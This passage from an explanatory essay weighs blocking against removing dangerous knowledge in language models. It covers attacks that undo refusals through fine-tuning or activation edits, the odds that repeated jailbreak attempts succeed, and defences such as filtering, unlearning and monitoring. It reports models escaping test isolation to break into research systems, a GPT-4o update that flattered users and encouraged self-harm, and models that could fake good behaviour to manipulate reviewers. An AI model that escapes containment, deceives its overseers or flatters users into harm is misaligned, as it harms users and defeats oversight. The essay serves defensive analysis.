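The open-book test is like a search that always returns the right page and nothing else. Real searches also return irrelevant and contradictory material, so a real agent might do worse. The questions also required only a fact from a single abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can use dangerous information it is given, but not that it could find that information or combine many papers into a working plan.

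Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, made the filtered models resist answering even when they were given the abstract. In this case, blocking access provided protection that removing knowledge could not. But none of the models resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned them and then supplied the abstract.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model which has forgotten tigers can reason about them again once a prompt defines them. They offer no experiment to support this, but the open-book test provides some evidence for it. If the agent has a search tool, the user doesn't need to know the definition, because the agent can look it up.

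Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering prompts and outputs, but they don't expect the filters to catch everything. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context, and a harmful request can consist of parts that each look harmless. A malicious user may also learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use the same tool to find the same information. This is convincing for a single fact on a public page, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together, an ability the open-book test doesn't measure.

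They also suggest a way to benefit from the same ability. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get help that other users could not. The knowledge would be easier to control because software can check every request to a database, while no comparable check exists for facts spread through a model's weights. The company would still have to trust the right people, and those people would have to keep the answers to themselves.

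### A model without tools can still talk

A model with no tools can still share what it knows in its replies. If it knows how to make a pathogen, removing its search engine, email and laboratory software does not stop it from writing out the method for a person to follow. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not handle attacks aimed at an agent's text output, because it checks only tool calls.

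A developer could treat the reply as one more tool call and check it before the user sees it. This would satisfy complete mediation, since every reply would pass through the check, but the rule would be much harder to write. Software can enforce "Send messages only to Alice" by checking the recipient, but "Reveal nothing that helps to make a weapon" requires a judgement about meaning. The check would probably need another language model, which can make mistakes.

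*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes applying least privilege to the model's abilities as well as its tools. The provider sets a privilege level g for each request, and an operator T_g turns the full weights θ into the weights used for that request:

θ(g) = T_g(θ), with T_g(θ) = θ at the highest level.

Easy or untrusted requests would run at a low level, and difficult ones at a higher level. Even if the weights used at a low level entirely lacked a dangerous ability, the provider would still hold the full weights, so the system as a whole would block access to the ability without removing it. As with a tool restriction, the protection works only if users can't change the setting.

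## Which guarantee does each threat call for?

Blocking is enough against people who can only send text to a model, provided someone also watches for attempts to get past the block. It fails against people who have the weights, so an open-weight release calls for removal. Even removal protects little if those people can easily find the removed material elsewhere.

Developers decide which guarantee they need by writing a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they can change and what resources they have. An adversary may be able to change only the prompt, or also the documents and tools the model uses, its activations, or its weights. The table also covers people who mean no harm and agents that go beyond their instructions.

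| Threat | Guarantee needed | What is not enough | How to test it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who comes across something by accident | Blocking on ordinary questions | Removal alone, if the model can still guess or infer the answer | Many ordinary questions, each asked several times | Rare wordings |
| Determined user of a hosted model | Several layers of blocking, with monitoring and account bans | Refusal training alone | Skilled attackers working against the whole service | New attacks, and harmful tasks split into harmless parts |
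| Customer who can fine-tune a hosted model | Blocking that the provider renews and tests after each fine-tune | Blocking applied once, or screening data by subject | Fine-tuning through the service on related, similar-looking and disguised data | Dangerous knowledge in data that passes the screening |
| Well-meaning user who customises an open model | Removal, or blocking that survives ordinary training | Blocking that the developer tested only on the original weights | Fine-tuning on common harmless data | Unusual data and settings |
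| Hostile downloader or thief of weights | Removal, if the missing material is hard to get | Blocking of any kind | Relearning tests on held-out facts, with many settings and kinds of tampering | Attackers who have the material |
| Agent acting beyond its instructions | Enforced limits on tools | Instructions, or removal of subject knowledge | Attempts to reach the forbidden result through every permitted tool | Harm done through permitted calls or text |
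| Person or rights holder demanding deletion | Retraining without the data, blocking of outputs, or both, depending on the duty | One of these when the duty covers both | A check of the training process, and attempts to extract the material | Inference from other data, and copies already downloaded |

### Users who can only send text

Ordinary users aren't looking for a way around a block, so refusal training or an output filter usually protects them from accidental disclosure. Developers can test this with many ordinary questions, but a clean result proves less than it may seem. If the model discloses something with probability f each time, the chance of seeing no disclosure in n independent questions is

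(1 − f)ⁿ.

A model that discloses the information at a rate of 3/n still has about a 5% chance of giving n clean answers in a row. With 3,000 clean answers, a developer can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A service that receives a million similar questions could still disclose the information up to about 1,000 times, which may be tolerable for an embarrassing remark but not for a pathogen recipe.

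A determined user can reword a request, paste in documents and keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the block. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Now suppose the provider also has a 9% chance, on each attempt, of catching the user before they succeed and closing the account. With p for the chance of success and q for the chance of being caught, the user succeeds before losing the account with probability

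p / (p + q) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%.

With ten accounts, the chance rises to 65%, which is one reason for providers to check who their customers are. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers and providers both learn from failures. But the example shows how a block that would be almost worthless by itself can be useful in a monitored service.

The test should therefore cover the whole service and must continue after launch. Anthropic gave government AI testing institutes in the US and UK access to several versions of its classifiers, which detect attempts to get past its safeguards. The institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. This is a good reason to trust the repair process, but not to believe that any version is free of weaknesses.

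### People who can train the model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that used such services to bring out harmful behaviour, and describes detecting disguised training data as an open problem. Screening training data by subject can also miss data that restores forgotten knowledge, since Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten names by training on questions that resembled the forgotten ones only in form.

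The provider still has the weights, so it can run unlearning again on each fine-tuned model, as Li and colleagues proposed, and repeat its tests before the customer gets access. It can also keep a classifier outside the model, where the customer's training can't change it.

Someone who trains an open model for customer service may remove a safeguard by accident. Even training on arithmetic or encyclopedia text has undone some blocks, while filtering held up against the encyclopedia text. Developers should test several rounds of training in a row, because open models are often modified and shared again by many users. This also makes it harder to say who is responsible for any harm.

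A hostile downloader can combine every method, including switching off filters, editing activations and training the model on dangerous texts. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of hostile examples, but when other teams attacked these defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

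Filtering withstands more fine-tuning, but thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training texts would hinder an attacker. They conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". If so, the useful measure is the total time, money and effort an attacker needs, including the effort of finding and checking the texts.

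Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. Attackers can also delete selected weights, merge several models, round the weights or distil the model into another. A safeguard that resists one of these may fail against another. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can do anything with them that a person who downloads an open-weight model can. The theft may do more damage than an open release, because a company that relies on blocking has probably left the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Such a company's guarantee therefore depends on protecting the weights from theft.

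### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can cause harm without any human adversary, but it can act only through the tools and systems it can reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models escaped their intended isolation and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Removing knowledge of a dangerous subject does little against this threat, because an agent can do damage with ordinary programming skills and look up whatever it lacks. Limits enforced by outside software are better suited to it, since they hold regardless of what the model has learned.

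Barez and colleagues suggest a different role for unlearning. Some models know a good deal about how developers train and test them, and a misaligned model could use this to manipulate its reviewers or fake good behaviour. New methods for unlearning that knowledge might prevent such behaviour, or reveal it before deployment. A capable model might work out from its prompts and tools what it no longer remembers, so a developer would still need the limits on tools.

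### What a provider can take back

Everything a user sends to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stronger safeguards lists measures a provider can add there: real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, rewards for reporting weaknesses, threat intelligence, rapid response and access controls. These measures are outside the weights, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

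A provider can also withdraw a model it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. They put its downloads at more than 3 million a month, and no reliable method exists to stop people from using or sharing their copies.

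Providers can also restore access selectively. In June 2026, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launch to comply with a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. The journalist Matt O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers.

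A developer who plans an open release can first offer the model as a hosted service and watch how people use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available through the company's website and API, with the weights to follow by November 4. That left less than two weeks to discover misuse and respond.

Casper and colleagues describe a more informative stage, in which the developer lets people fine-tune the hosted model. The developer would usually not restrict the training data, because the aim is to see what people would do with the weights. The developer could also release some layers and keep the rest on a server, but attackers can often reconstruct small hidden parts, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down.

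### One dangerous subject, released two ways

Suppose a developer wants to withhold methods for making a virus spread more easily. The developer could offer a model as a hosted service or release its weights. To withhold the methods, it could use any of the four families of blocking or filter the training data.

A hosted model with refusal training declines most direct requests for dangerous knowledge, and monitoring can catch users who keep trying. The provider can also make exceptions for vaccine researchers. If the model's weights are released, anyone who downloads them can suppress the refusal direction or train the model to comply, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights.

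Unlearning gives the hosted service a second barrier, because a user who gets past the refusal may still receive a poor answer. It can also make the model worse at ordinary virology, as it did with Zephyr-7B. For the open release, unlearning offers some protection against people who use the model as published, but further training can undo it, even by accident.

By restricting tools, the provider can stop a hosted agent from ordering laboratory supplies or searching certain databases, but the agent could still explain the methods in its replies. These restrictions don't apply in the open release, because downloaders connect the model to their own tools.

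A cross-attention edit would matter only if the developer also offered an image model, which might draw a labelled diagram of the equipment. Such edits work best when a concept depends on a few words. Laboratory methods can be described in many ways, so the edit would probably be weak even in a hosted service. An attacker with the weights could also search for a text vector that produces the diagram.

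Filtering the training data is the only one of the five that gives much protection in the open release. An attacker would have to collect texts on the subject and either train the model on them or supply them in the prompt. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, no defence held against an attacker who did both. In the hosted service, filtering adds protection if someone steals the weights, and the provider can still control which documents the model retrieves. But approved vaccine researchers would need a separate database or model to get the missing knowledge.

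### Keeping the knowledge available to defenders

A provider that blocks knowledge can lift the block for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills for finding and fixing a weakness also help someone exploit it. Security professionals who pass a check can join one of three tiers, which let them use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks.

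According to Anthropic's help page, companies that use the API or the enterprise service can apply for any tier, and independent researchers can apply for the Defense Access tier. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic also required these users to let it retain their data, so it could still monitor them after removing some of the blocks.

OpenAI has similar arrangements for biology. Under the terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity, use its access only for the research it described, and report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at any time. A more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, is available to selected partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several, including a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA and a coalition that develops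 vaccines.

These arrangements depend on choosing the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. They also favour established organisations. A scientist without an institution can't meet OpenAI's requirement to prove an affiliation, however legitimate the work. Open weights have the opposite problem, since they are available to every attacker as well as every defender.

### Is removal worth its price?

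The case for removal starts with open models, where blocking is weak. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable and report that researchers have repeatedly undone unlearning within dozens of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues prefer filtering training data for the same reason.

Deeb and Roger warn that developers overestimate resistance to adversarial prompts, and this applies to hosted models too. Even if one search finds no successful prompt, a better search might. With removal, developers don't have to anticipate every wording, although they still have to show that the knowledge is gone.

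But Deeb and Roger also accept that blocking may be enough for safety, and Ren and colleagues think it may be enough for many commercial services. This is persuasive while the weights stay secret and the provider can respond to new attacks, but an open release gives up both conditions.

Barez and colleagues object that removing knowledge also takes it away from defenders and can have effects that are hard to predict. For example, a model that has lost one way to make a chemical might arrive at a harmful substance by another route. Li and colleagues had similar doubts about unlearning chemistry.

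Web search further weakens the case for removal because, as O'Brien et al. and Shumailov et al. both recognise, it can resupply the missing knowledge. A provider that lets its model search the web therefore needs a safeguard that stops the model from using dangerous knowledge it finds. If that safeguard works, it may also stop the model from repeating dangerous knowledge in its weights, in which case removal would add little.

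Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with knowledge of a subject may make better use of a search engine, just as human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a model without that knowledge is less dangerous than one with it, even when both can search, so removal would still be useful where search is available.

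How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It has worked fairly well for dangerous biology, but Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt on gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how difficult that separation may be. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training texts and practice environments but kept its general coding skills. The filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

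This is a reduction in ability, far short of removal. Part of the reason may be that K3.1 Pro was made by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. If K3's training data included texts about hacking, filtering the later data would have left that knowledge in place. General programming skill may also account for much of the score.

Moonshot stated the more modest aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can meet that standard while releasing a dangerous model, as long as a more dangerous one already exists. This is reasonable for judging the harm that one release adds, but the frontier includes hosted models, whose providers can monitor users and withdraw access. Comparing the release with other downloadable models would better show what it gives an attacker.

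Removal seems worthwhile in open models when a subject is very dangerous, few users need it, and the removed material is hard to find elsewhere. Parts of biology may meet these conditions. Cybersecurity fits them poorly because so many people need the same knowledge for defence. For hosted models, removal mainly protects against theft of the model and undiscovered attacks, and the provider has to weigh that protection against the value of giving trusted users access to the knowledge.

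### Deletion in privacy and copyright

A person who wants a company to delete their data usually has no interest in attacking the model. The guarantee they need depends on the company's legal duty, which may concern the data's influence on the weights, the model's outputs, or both.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions for some research and other purposes. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers often apply this right to trained models as well as to stored data. It is still disputed whether the right covers models. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read the right as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked.

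If the duty covers influence on the weights, the company can meet it by retraining without the person's records, but not by training the model to refuse questions about the person. If the duty covers outputs, refusal or a filter may help, while a retrained model might still produce the information from other sources. Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs.

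Retraining a large model for every request would be extremely expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by planning for deletion. For example, they could divide the data into 20 equal portions and train a separate component on each, so that one person's request affects only one component. But if 20 people make requests and each person's data are in a random portion, the expected share of components that need retraining is

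1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A company could instead collect requests and retrain at intervals, which saves money but makes people wait.

Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific records that a company can identify. But the law treats a record as either deleted or not, and unlearning can remove it partially. One test of deletion is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers don't yet have an effective way to do this for large language models, so failing to detect a record is weak evidence that it was deleted.

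Because of the limit Thudi and colleagues found, an auditor also needs evidence of how the model was trained. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods, called proof of training, that could let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the details.

A publisher's copyright claim might concern the use of its books in training, passages the model has memorised, or outputs that resemble the books. Bogen and colleagues note that useful models memorise part of their training data almost exactly, so a claim about memorised text may concern the weights even if a filter stops the model from reproducing that text. A filter that looks for matching passages would also miss a new picture of a protected character. No filter can control what people later do with an output, which may affect whether the use is lawful.

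Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess. Bogen and colleagues think that removing such material may be necessary, but that removal won't guarantee acceptable outputs.

A company that has openly released a model's weights can respond to a later claim by retraining the model and replacing the published version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.
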